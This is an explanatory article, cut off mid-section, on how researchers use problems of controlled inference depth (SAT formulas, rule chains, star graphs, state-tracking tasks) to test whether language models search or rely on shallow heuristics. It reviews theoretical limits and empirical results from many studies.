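# Testing whether language models search or rely on shallow heuristics, using problems of controlled inference depth

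## What inference depth is and how a test can control it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers test its reasoning by giving it problems with known answers, such as puzzles and logical formulas, and counting how many it gets right. A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have worked through the consequences of the problem's conditions, trying possibilities and dropping those that fail. Or it may have used a shallow heuristic, a rule for choosing an answer from local or surface features, such as the problem's length, without working out what follows from the conditions. A heuristic can work well on problems that resemble the training data and fail on others, so predicting how a model will do on harder or unfamiliar problems requires knowing which method it uses.

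Problems of controlled inference depth can help test whether a language model searches or relies on shallow heuristics. Their makers know in advance how many dependent steps, or how much trial and error, an answer takes, and they can vary that amount while keeping the length and wording much the same. Some makers build each problem around a planned solution, such as a chain of rules with a set number of links. Others collect puzzles such as Sudoku, or generate random logical formulas near the satisfiability threshold (the ratio of clauses to variables at which large random formulas switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable), then run a solver on each one to measure how much work it takes.

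### Propagation, search and backtracking

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, each with possible values, and rules that a solution must meet all at once. In Sudoku the variables are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the rules forbid a repeated digit in any row, column or box. The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, is the case where every variable is either true or false and the rules are clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. In 2-SAT each clause has two literals; in 3-SAT it has three. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values makes all its clauses true, and unsatisfiable if none does. Here is a small one that mixes both clause lengths:

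(a or b or c), (a or not b), (a or not c), (not a or d)

No single clause settles the value of any variable, so a solver has to try a value. Suppose it sets a to false. The second clause then requires b to be false, and the third requires c to be false. Drawing forced conclusions like these, one after another, is called propagation. But with a, b and c all false, the first clause fails. The solver backtracks by withdrawing the trial value and everything that followed from it, then sets a to true. The last clause now forces d to be true, and all four clauses hold whatever b and c are. Search is the whole procedure of trying a value, following its consequences and backtracking when they conflict.

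The assignment with a and d true and b and c false is a witness, which anyone can check against the clauses and which proves the formula satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula has no witness, so showing that it is unsatisfiable takes a refutation, a proof that every possible assignment fails. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, therefore separate a decision version of SAT, where yes or no is enough, from a search version, where a "yes" must come with a satisfying assignment. They also trace the procedure above to the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm of 1962, which is still a key component of SAT solvers. Newer solvers also learn a new clause from each conflict.

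Many problems need no search. Take a formula that starts with the bare fact x1 and continues (not x1 or x2), (not x2 or x3), and so on up to (not x99 or x100). The clause (not x1 or x2) amounts to "if x1 then x2", so x1 gives x2, x2 gives x3, and propagation arrives at x100 after 99 conclusions without a single guess. Compare a much shorter formula:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or z), (not x or not z)

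Propagation cannot start here because every clause still has two open literals, so a solver that relies on it must try a value before it can infer anything. If x is false, the first clause makes y true and the second makes it false. If x is true, z must likewise be both true and false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, but showing this for these four clauses takes a trial assumption that the chain of a hundred variables never needs.

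### Chain length, nesting and search size

Writers on reasoning tests use "depth" for at least three different quantities. Chain length is the number of consecutive steps that each depend on the previous result. Nesting is the number of trial assumptions a solver must keep open at once. Search size is the total amount of trial and error, often measured by the conflict count, which is the number of dead ends a SAT solver reaches.

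Any one of the three can be high while the other two are low. The implication chain has a length of 99, no nesting and no dead ends. A solver given a hundred copies of the formula in a, b, c and d, each with its own variables, meets a hundred dead ends if it always tries "false" first for each copy of a. Yet it never has more than one assumption open, and no line of inference is longer than a few steps. If a test reports only "depth 100", readers can't tell which of these problems it used, and the two would strain a reasoner in different ways.

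*Generalising unit-refutation completeness and SLUR via nested input resolution* (Gwynne and Kullmann, 2012) uses a formal measure of nesting based on a series of procedures. The first, r_1, is propagation. The second, r_2, makes a literal true permanently if making it false leads r_1 to a contradiction. The third, r_3, runs the same test with r_2 in place of r_1, and each later procedure uses the one before it in the same way. The hardness of an unsatisfiable formula is the smallest k for which r_k finds the contradiction. The four clauses in x, y and z have hardness 2, because r_1 can derive nothing from them, while r_2 rules out "x false" and then finds the conflict over z.

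They also show that Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if a and b then c" together with facts and prohibitions, have hardness at most 1, and that formulas with two literals per clause (2-SAT) have hardness at most 2, however long the formula is. A test designer who stretches a 2-SAT contradiction from ten implications to a thousand therefore makes the chain longer but leaves the nesting unchanged.

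*Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013) defines a similar number for puzzles, the trial-and-error depth, which is the fewest levels of nested trials that solve the puzzle. A puzzle that can be solved with the basic rules alone has depth 0, so this depth is one lower than hardness. By this measure, the four-clause formula has depth 1.

Extra nesting makes a method of this sort much slower. In *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation*, Gwynne and Kullmann (2013) give a time bound that grows with the length of the formula multiplied by the number of variables to the power 2k − 2. For k = 1, that power equals 1. With 100 variables, it is 10,000 for k = 2 and 100 million for k = 3.

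### Why a "known" depth depends on the method

Required inference depth is the fewest dependent steps, or nested trial assumptions, needed to reach the answer using a stated set of inference rules. The rules have to be stated because a different set can lower either number.

Nesting is the easiest to bypass. Resolution, a rule that merges two clauses by cancelling a variable, turns (x or y) and (x or not y) into x. The other pair gives "not x" in the same way, so the contradiction appears without any trial assumption. A method specific to 2-SAT also avoids assumptions, and it works for any formula of that type. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The solver draws an arrow for every implication that the clauses contain, then looks for a variable from which arrows lead to its own negation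 and back again. Such a loop exists exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. In the example, it runs from x to z to "not x" to y and back to x.

A chain can also be resolved in fewer steps than it has links. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use a standard method for deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. The method starts with all pairs of points joined by a single link. The next round marks every pair joined by two links through a midpoint, and later rounds combine longer paths in the same way. The path length covered doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000 links, which would take 1,000 steps to follow one link at a time. However, the method must keep track of all pairs of points at once, including the many that turn out not to matter.

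According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this path-doubling shortcut does not extend to Horn formulas in general unless two complexity classes, NC and P, are equal, which most theorists doubt. (NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve very fast, and P contains those that one processor can solve in a reasonable, or polynomial, time.) The obstacle is that a rule with two premises can't be applied until both have been derived. A tester who wants to make shortcuts less likely is better off with rules that combine several earlier conclusions than with a chain of single-premise rules. The result concerns the hardest Horn formulas, though, so a particular formula may still allow a shortcut.

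Search size also depends on the search method. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small transformers on CountDown, a game with 1,152 possible search paths in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model was trained on transcripts of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and it made more mistakes on problems where the search program had made more. Another was trained only on correct solutions. Given many independent attempts, it solved most of the test problems within ten, while depth-first search hit far more dead ends than that. The comparison is a little loose, since it covers only solved problems and equates a failed attempt with a dead end. Still, a conflict count measures the work done by the solver that produced it, and another method may need much less work on the same problem.

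These better methods still work out the consequences of the conditions, but in fewer steps, so none of them is a shallow heuristic. A model that gets a "depth 50" problem right with little visible effort may have used one of them, and a tester has to rule that out before calling the answer a guess.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer updates all positions in parallel, and each position can use information from others. One pass through the stack produces one new token. The number of layers is the same however long the text is, which limits how many operations the model can perform one after another before it produces a token.

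Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this ceiling precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that constant-depth circuits with gates that count their inputs can simulate a single pass of a transformer with realistic numerical precision. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC0. If the usual conjectures about complexity classes hold, TC0 excludes SAT and even satisfiability for Horn formulas, which simple propagation can decide. No transformer that answers in a single pass could then be right on all such formulas of every length.

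The conjectures are unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that it remains open even whether TC0 is smaller than P. The more important caveat for practical testing is that the limits concern inputs that grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that small cases may be easy.

The networks that a fixed number of layers can handle may be quite large. The path-doubling construction needs 18 layers plus two for each doubling. By Merrill and Sabharwal's count, a transformer with 32 layers and suitable weights could in principle decide whether a path exists in any network of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers could do it for about 2.1 billion. (Their general formula rounds down and gives 64 for 32 layers.) The construction also requires blank positions in the input equal to the cube of the number of points, or about two million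 for 128 points. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter result for a simplified transformer. With L layers it can handle paths of up to 3^L links, so 9 for two layers and 27 for three, and with non-negative weights it can do no better. So theory alone does not show that a model would be unable to use the true method on a test that forbids written working and uses chains of eight or ten links.

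### What written steps add

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps and reads them back in, and each new token starts another pass through the layers. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long working, the reasoning trace, before they answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a logical circuit with T gates can. The number of written steps, rather than the number of layers, then limits how many operations can follow one another. Their experiments supported this on three tasks that theorists believe to be serial, such as working out the output of a circuit. Small transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed, while those that wrote steps succeeded with only a few layers.

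How much a transformer gains from written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds little. A number proportional to n lets a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and tracks which of finitely many states it is in. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which include Horn satisfiability. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum numbers of written steps for a range of algorithmic problems in a simplified type of transformer. They also point to experiments in which models needed written steps even for problems inside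 TC0, such as telling whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Trained models can therefore do less in a single pass than a transformer with ideal weights could.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a seven-layer transformer that uses search to decide every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size, writing out its assumptions, deductions and backtracking. Its central operation is to multiply two lists of ones and zeros entry by entry and add up the results. One list records which literals a clause contains, and the other records which literals are not yet false. The total is the number of literals that could still make the clause true. If the total is zero, there is a conflict. If it is one and the remaining literal has no value yet, that literal must be true. The transformer does this for all clauses in the same pass, so the length of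 its working does not depend on the number of clauses.

For a formula with p variables, the built model is guaranteed to write at most p × 2^(p+1) tokens. On the random formulas that Pan and colleagues tried, it never wrote more than 8p × 2^(0.08p). With 20 variables, the guaranteed limit is about 42 million tokens, but the model wrote fewer than 500. It made no mistakes on these formulas. Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary small transformers on similar written search traces. These gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time on formulas with as many variables as in training, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution. Accuracy dropped steeply on formulas with more variables. A transformer can therefore carry out real search in writing, and it can learn to do so within a range of sizes without learning the general procedure.

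### What each reading predicts

Theory permits both search and shortcuts, so only the pattern of a model's successes and failures can show which one it uses. To test this, the tester varies the depth while keeping the number of variables, the number of clauses and the wording fixed. A model that reasons through the problem has more to do at greater depth, so it should make more errors. If the model instead answers from size or wording, its accuracy should stay the same across depths but change when those surface features change.

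It is hard to vary inference depth while keeping everything else fixed, because deeper problems often have fewer solutions, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. In the formula with a, b, c and d, 4 of the 16 possible assignments work, so a random guess gives a valid witness one time in four. Hazra and colleagues found that ordinary language models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o, did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, stayed level as that share changed.

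Relabelling a problem means renaming its variables and reordering its clauses, which changes the text but not the logic. If accuracy drops after relabelling, the model was relying on names or order. Even a solver that searches may do better or worse on a single problem after relabelling if it tries variables in order of appearance, but its average accuracy over many problems should hold steady. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of search than it looks, because relabelling preserves clause density (the number of clauses divided by the number of variables), and a heuristic could rely on that.

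A witness, meaning an assignment that satisfies the formula, is harder to guess than a verdict. On a test with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, random guessing scores 50% on average, and a model that always answers "satisfiable" is right on every satisfiable formula. Es-sebbani and colleagues found behavior close to this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On one family of satisfiable 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses, all of its verdicts were correct but only 1.7% of its assignments were valid. On unsatisfiable formulas with five clauses, it got no verdicts right. A search that ends in "satisfiable" has found an assignment, so a correct verdict without a valid assignment suggests that the model did not search, or at least did not finish a search properly.

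If a model is searching, its effort should rise with depth. In a reasoning model, trace length is only a rough measure of effort, because in Pan's construction one written token can stand for deductions over every clause at once. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on search transcripts that left out one intermediate step, and it did as well as their best CountDown model, so part of the search can happen without appearing in the text. Trace length can also overstate the amount of search, since a model may keep writing to no purpose.

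Errors are most informative when they follow a shortcut that the tester can name. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to tell which points of a random network are connected. The models were almost perfect on new networks of the same type but almost always wrong on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, although the longest path in each chain, nine links, is within the theoretical reach of two layers. The models had learned a shortcut of judging two points connected when both had many links, which is usually correct in random networks but useless in chains. Renaming the points would not have exposed this shortcut, because the number of links at a point does not depend on its name. When trained only on networks with paths short enough for their depth, the models learned the real algorithm. Once testers have a candidate shortcut, they can compute the answer it would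 give to each problem and add problems where that answer is wrong.

### How errors add up in a faithful reasoner

Testers most often report that accuracy falls as problems get deeper, and this result needs a baseline. Suppose a reasoner follows the correct method and gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the answer, it solves a problem of d steps with probability p^d. At 99% per step, that is about 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100. Accuracy falls even though the reasoner uses the same correct method throughout, so a decline alone does not show that a model is using a heuristic.

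A tester can estimate p from problems with one or two steps, then check whether accuracy on longer problems follows the curve the formula predicts. Yes-or-no questions need a correction because a faulty derivation still reaches the right answer about half the time, which raises the expected score at 50 steps from 0.61 to about 0.80. A model that checks its work and corrects mistakes should score above the curve.

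A drop below the expected accuracy may suggest that a model relies on shallow heuristics, but it can have other causes. The length of the output may be capped, or d may not count the steps a problem requires. For example, if d counts levels of nesting and each added level doubles the number of steps, a reasoner with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 53% of the time at level 6 (64 steps) and 8% of the time at level 8 (256 steps). Plotted against the level, accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, even though the reasoner has used the same method throughout.

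## Rule chains and graph paths with a set number of steps

Chains of rules and paths through graphs are the easiest problems of known depth to make, because the program that creates the links can count them. In 2022 and 2024, two research groups trained networks on such problems and found that the networks had learned shortcuts.

### A network that relied on the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts about a person ("Alice is happy"), rules with one to three conditions ("if happy and smart, then sad") and a query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules. Each problem is labelled with a depth from 0 to 6. For a true query, this is the depth of the shallowest proof, and for a false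 one, it is how far a solver must go before every possible proof has failed. The problems are Horn formulas, so propagation alone solves them.

The network was BERT, an early transformer that here processed the whole problem and output its answer in one pass, without written steps. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT could implement the correct method. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of propagation, and this version solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT failed at depth 6, the cause had to be what it had learned.

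They then generated training problems in two ways. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The label-first generator decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either can produce any problem in the family, but with different frequencies. Each generator supplied 80,000 problems per depth, and a separate BERT learned from each set. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

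| Training set | Test set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

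Each network appears to reason almost perfectly on problems from its own generator. On the other generator's problems, the rule-first network's accuracy falls almost to chance (50%) at depth 6. In the bottom row, accuracy is lowest at depth 2 and then rises. Errors that accumulate with each step cannot explain this rise, because they would make accuracy keep falling as depth increases.

The networks could use the number of rules as a cue. An extra rule can add conclusions but never remove any, so queries in problems with many rules are more often true. In the rule-first data, about 50% of the problems with 38 rules had a true query, compared with 93% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues tested this cue by rebalancing the rule-first data so that, up to 80 rules, the number of rules was unrelated to the answer. At depth 6, the original rule-first network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on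 the original problems to 88.3% on the rebalanced ones. A network trained on the rebalanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems at that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

The rule count therefore explains only part of the failure. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also help to predict the answer, and combinations of cues predict it better than any one alone. Removing these three cues together would have meant generating at least 55 times as many problems and discarding most of them. Training on a mixture of problems from the two generators did not help much either. A BERT trained this way scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture but 55.2% on a label-first variant that allowed more alternative proofs. BERT is small by current standards, and later models write out their steps, so these scores are weak evidence about them. A tester can still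 apply the same method to later models by holding the depth fixed, changing the generator and checking whether accuracy drops.

### The star graph and the next-edge rule

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a shortcut caused by the way language models are trained. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run outward from a central node. For example, a star might have the arms 7→2→9 and 7→4→5. The network receives the four edges in random order, then the start (7) and the goal (5), and must write the path 7, 4, 5. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one edge leads into 5 and only one into 4. Working forwards requires looking to the end of the arms before choosing between 2 and 4.

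In standard training, a network predicts each token of an answer with the correct earlier tokens as input. Given "7, 4", it can find the next number by looking for the edge that begins with 4. This rule ignores the goal, but it works for every node of the path except the first one after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the rule, only one token per answer still depends on the goal. To predict that token, the network must trace the whole arm backwards internally. A partly correct trace doesn't improve the prediction, so training gives the network almost no guidance towards the full method.

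Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 graphs until each network fitted its training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose an arm at random, so they found the right path about one time in d, where d is the number of arms. To confirm that the networks had learned the next-edge rule, they supplied a randomly chosen first node. The networks followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time in almost every setting, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers ran from the goal back to the centre instead, even the networks trained from scratch learned the task.

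In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) qualify the earlier finding of complete failure. They asked only for the first node on the correct arm, so there were no later tokens for the next-edge rule to fit. They trained each model on arms of a single length and counted it as successful if it beat random choice by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of arms. A small eight-layer transformer managed arms of three nodes, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after training on the task. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven from examples in the prompt, with its reasoning trace switched off.

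These depths are far below what Ye and colleagues' theory allows for eight layers, so the obstacle again seems to be learning the method rather than having enough layers to run it. Other results from Xu and colleagues support this. Models trained on arms of five nodes could solve arms of up to eight at test time, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. When the trained language models failed on longer arms, they mostly named a node on the correct arm but too far from the centre. A model that traces backwards and stops too soon would make this error, whereas one that picks an arm at random would usually name a node next to the centre. Models that learned to write out the backward trace solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

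### Lookahead and branching

The depth of a star graph is easy to state because its shape is simple, but in a general graph the length of the path can greatly overstate the work needed to choose a first step. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore describe each problem by its branching B, the number of edges that leave the start node, and its lookahead L, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct first step. Breadth-first search moves outward from the start along all branches at once, one edge per round. It can stop when it reaches the goal or when every branch still open passes through the same first node.

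One of their examples has the edges 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to find a path from 5 to 6. Two edges leave node 5, so B = 2. The first round of the search reaches 4 and 3. The second reaches 1 (through 4) and the goal, 6 (through 3), so the first step is 3 and L = 2.

If we add the edges 6→7, 7→8 and 8→9 and make 9 the goal, the search reaches nodes 1 and 6 after two rounds, and either branch could still lead to the goal. In the third round, node 1 is a dead end and only node 7 remains, which lies beyond 3. This settles the first step, so L = 3 although the path has five links. L would still be 3 if the path continued for another hundred links after 9.

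Older graph tests look easy by this measure. On the hard part of the NLGraph benchmark, the average lookahead is at most about 1.8, and two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, scored 99% and 96%. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and branchings of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with ten graphs for each combination. Each graph had exactly one path to the goal, and the models had to write it out in full.

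R1 and o3-mini found paths at greater lookaheads than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, then fell to zero. The drop came at smaller lookaheads on graphs with more branches. The larger o3 (April 2025) was run on only a few of the tests. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more. Each combination of lookahead and branch count had only ten graphs, so the 10% reflects very few successes.

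Even a model that does search would show part of this decline. Following B branches for L links takes roughly B × L edge lookups, so a graph with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 needs about 1,600. At 99.9% accuracy per lookup, a searcher that fails if it makes any error would solve about one such graph in five. With more branches, it would also fail at smaller lookaheads, as the tested models did.

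### Token limits and the errors behind them

A cap on output length could produce the same drop, as critics of an earlier study on scaled puzzles had argued. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each response ended and found that R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the length limit. The models' responses got longer as lookahead increased to a moderate level, then got shorter on the harder graphs. The responses also mentioned edges from the start of the prompt, so the models had not lost the beginning of the input.

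This rules out the cap, but a model that keeps searching should write more as the graph gets deeper, and the average output got shorter. Early mistakes can shorten the output, because a model that overlooks an edge can take the correct branch for a dead end and finish its search too soon. If the rate of mistakes were constant, however, the average length would level off as the lookahead grew. Since it fell, the models must have either made mistakes earlier on large graphs, perhaps because they had longer lists of edges to scan, or given up earlier.

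Hand-sorted traces suggest that slips explain the errors, at least for R1. In 20 cases with a lookahead of 300 or more where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked an edge partway along in 15 and one of the start node's edges in 5. After that it usually continued correctly down the wrong branch. In another 20 cases R1 gave a false path, and in 16 of these it had stopped following the graph and invented an edge to complete the path. OpenAI does not release the traces of o3 and o3-mini, so outsiders cannot sort their errors in the same way.

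Guessing is easier to see in a second version of the task. Rameshkumar and colleagues translated each graph into sentences with nonsense words ("If someone is cetgu, they are imuack") and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy began to collapse at smaller lookaheads, around 16 to 32, then settled near the level of random choice, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy while writing fewer than ten tokens on average. The scores on these deeper problems no longer measure search, so reporting only the average over all depths would have given GPT-4o credit for reasoning it did not do.

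### Why a chain tests state tracking

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains of up to 1,536 links, in which a single edge leaves each node. A chain's lookahead is always 1, and a solver has no choices to search through. It only has to find the edge that begins at its current node, follow it and repeat. This is state tracking, which means keeping a position or a set of values correct through a series of updates.

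The models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on long chains. When the prompt listed the edges in path order, every model was almost perfect, so the difficulty was in repeatedly finding the right edge in a shuffled list. This difficulty also contributes to errors on branching graphs. To isolate search, a tester could compare a graph that needs 200 lookups across two branches with a shuffled chain of 200 links, and attribute only the difference in performance to the branching.

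### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measures state tracking. It varies the number of updates from 5 to 50, in steps of five, across three domains, none of which requires trial and error. In the grid domain, a model rotates and shifts the contents of a three-by-three grid. In the pointer domain, it updates seven variables that must hold different digits. In the social domain, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, each new tie can imply others, and the final question is about a single pair.

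Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each attempted 40 problems per length and domain, for a total of 6,000 trials. Chapra and colleagues had no access to reasoning models, and much stronger models have since replaced all five.

For each model and domain, they fitted the slip formula p^N, where N is the number of updates and p the chance of getting one right. Claude's fitted p was 0.987 for pointers, 0.929 for the grid and 0.863 for social ties. They report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy in the grid and pointer domains. The published scores allow a direct check. This table sets some of them beside the accuracy that the fitted p implies, in percent:

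| Updates | Claude, pointers: scored | Implied | Claude, grid: scored | Implied | DeepSeek, pointers: scored | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 | 94 | 57.5 | 69 | 37.5 | 79 |
| 10 | 90 | 88 | 25 | 48 | 30 | 63 |
| 20 | 67.5 | 77 | 7.5 | 23 | 52.5 | 40 |
| 30 | 57.5 | 68 | 10 | 11 | 35 | 25 |
| 40 | 57.5 | 59 | 7.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 16 |
| 50 | 55 | 52 | 10 | 3 | 12.5 | 10 |

Each score comes from 40 problems, so a gap of 10 or even 15 points can be chance. Claude's scores on the pointer problems fit well with slips accumulating over the steps, and so does the position of its errors. At a constant slip rate of 1.3% per step, the first error in a failed attempt should come at about step 16 on average, and the measured average was 17.7. Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores in the grid domain are also fairly close to their fitted curves.

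Accumulated slips alone cannot explain DeepSeek's pointer scores, because the model would then do far better with 5 updates than with 20, and it did worse with 5. Most of its failures on short problems must have a cause that does not grow with length, such as misreading a rule of the task. Claude's grid scores do not fit a steady accumulation of slips either, because they fall too fast at first and then level off near 10%. The written steps contained an error in 21% of Claude's correct grid answers, so some of its successes on longer problems may not have come from correct tracking.

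If one error is enough to fail a problem, later errors cannot lower the score further. Accuracy then falls below p^N only if the chance of a first error at each step rises as the work gets longer. Chapra and colleagues treat p^N as optimistic because one error makes later errors more likely, but that does not affect this kind of score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports both effects in an experiment that gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the text. A curve steeper than p^N can therefore come from a model that keeps to one method but executes it less reliably in longer work.

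The social domain comes closest to a sudden collapse. With 5 updates, Claude scored 35%, Gemini 32.5% and DeepSeek 20%. With 10, only Claude scored above zero, at 5%. But N understates how much inference is needed, since one new alliance can change the relations of many of the 45 pairs of agents. Most of the drop also happens below 5 updates, where the benchmark has no data.

The few correct answers at greater depth look like guesses. Claude gave 9 correct answers in 240 attempts with 25 or more updates, while its fitted p implies about 2. Across the whole domain, 56% of its correct answers followed faulty working. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that some models accumulate slips and some evidence of lucky answers in the hardest domain, but it shows no clear point at which a model switches from tracking to a heuristic.

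Chapra and colleagues suggest that the social collapse reflects a limit of the transformer architecture, but their own tests of different prompts weaken that explanation. On problems with 15 updates, Claude's accuracy stayed at 0% when it was told to restate every relation after each update, but rose to 20% when labels marked each agent's position. A change of layout would not help if the architecture made the task impossible. However, the sample was only 20 problems.

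Scoring faults can also make accuracy appear to collapse as depth increases. In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 answered 90% of logical entailment questions correctly at depth four when asked for only a label, but 0% when asked to reason first. Two other models scored 0% with both prompts at every depth from two to five. Guessing among a few labels would score above 0%, so a mismatch between the models' output and the scoring program is a more likely cause than depth. Chapra and colleagues count unreadable answers separately to avoid this problem.

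### What extra layers, recurrence and written steps add

More computation per answer should let a model predict more steps ahead, and *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more. The task uses a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. At every tick, a hidden rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of the two cells on each side. A network sees ten successive rows and must predict the row one to four ticks later. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and the test uses none from the training data, so the network has to work out the rule and then apply it repeatedly.

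A four-layer transformer predicted the whole next row correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 40% for the row two steps ahead and to below 25% for three or four steps. If it had made errors at the same 5% rate on each step, its accuracy at two steps would have been about 90%. The network had learned to find a rule and apply it once, but mostly not to apply it twice in a single forward pass. Widening the layers barely helped. Adding layers improved accuracy at two and three steps, but even 16 layers were not enough for four.

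Recurrence reuses the same layers or passes a stored memory forward, so a network can carry out more operations without more layers. One design in *Beyond Memorization* reads the rows in segments and passes a memory from each segment to the next. It could predict two ticks ahead. The plain transformer also reached two ticks, but no further, with adaptive computation time, which lets the network vary how many times it repeats its layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model built on a similar principle, with a block of layers that can repeat any number of times before the model produces a token.

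The four-layer transformer reached further when it wrote out intermediate steps. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final prediction, it learned to write intermediate tokens that let it reach three ticks. Training it on the correct intermediate rows raised its accuracy above 90% at all four distances. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result that each written step adds an operation to the sequence. It also shows how much depends on training, because the network could write intermediate steps in both cases but reached the full distance only when it was trained on the correct ones.

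Rodkin and colleagues also turned the task into a game for language models, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands by a hidden rule. With seven players and a rule that depends only on a player and the two immediate neighbours, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 72% of the time when predicting one round ahead and 69% when predicting four. Because the decline was so small, few of its errors came from applying the rule repeatedly. More came from failing to find the rule or from the scoring, since the program that read the models' answers was only about 80% accurate. With 20 players and a rule that depends on more neighbours, no model reached 10% accuracy even one round ahead, so the harder game is little help in measuring how many steps ahead a model can reason.

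## Random 3-SAT problems around the satisfiability threshold

Solving a random 3-SAT formula can require trial and error, unlike following a plain chain of rules, and a tester can adjust how much by changing the clause density. A program generates each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half, until the formula has the chosen number of clauses.

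### The phase transition and the cost of solving

For large random 3-SAT formulas, the satisfiability threshold is about 4.27 clauses per variable. As the ratio rises past this point, the formulas suddenly go from almost all satisfiable to almost all unsatisfiable. Researchers call this change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

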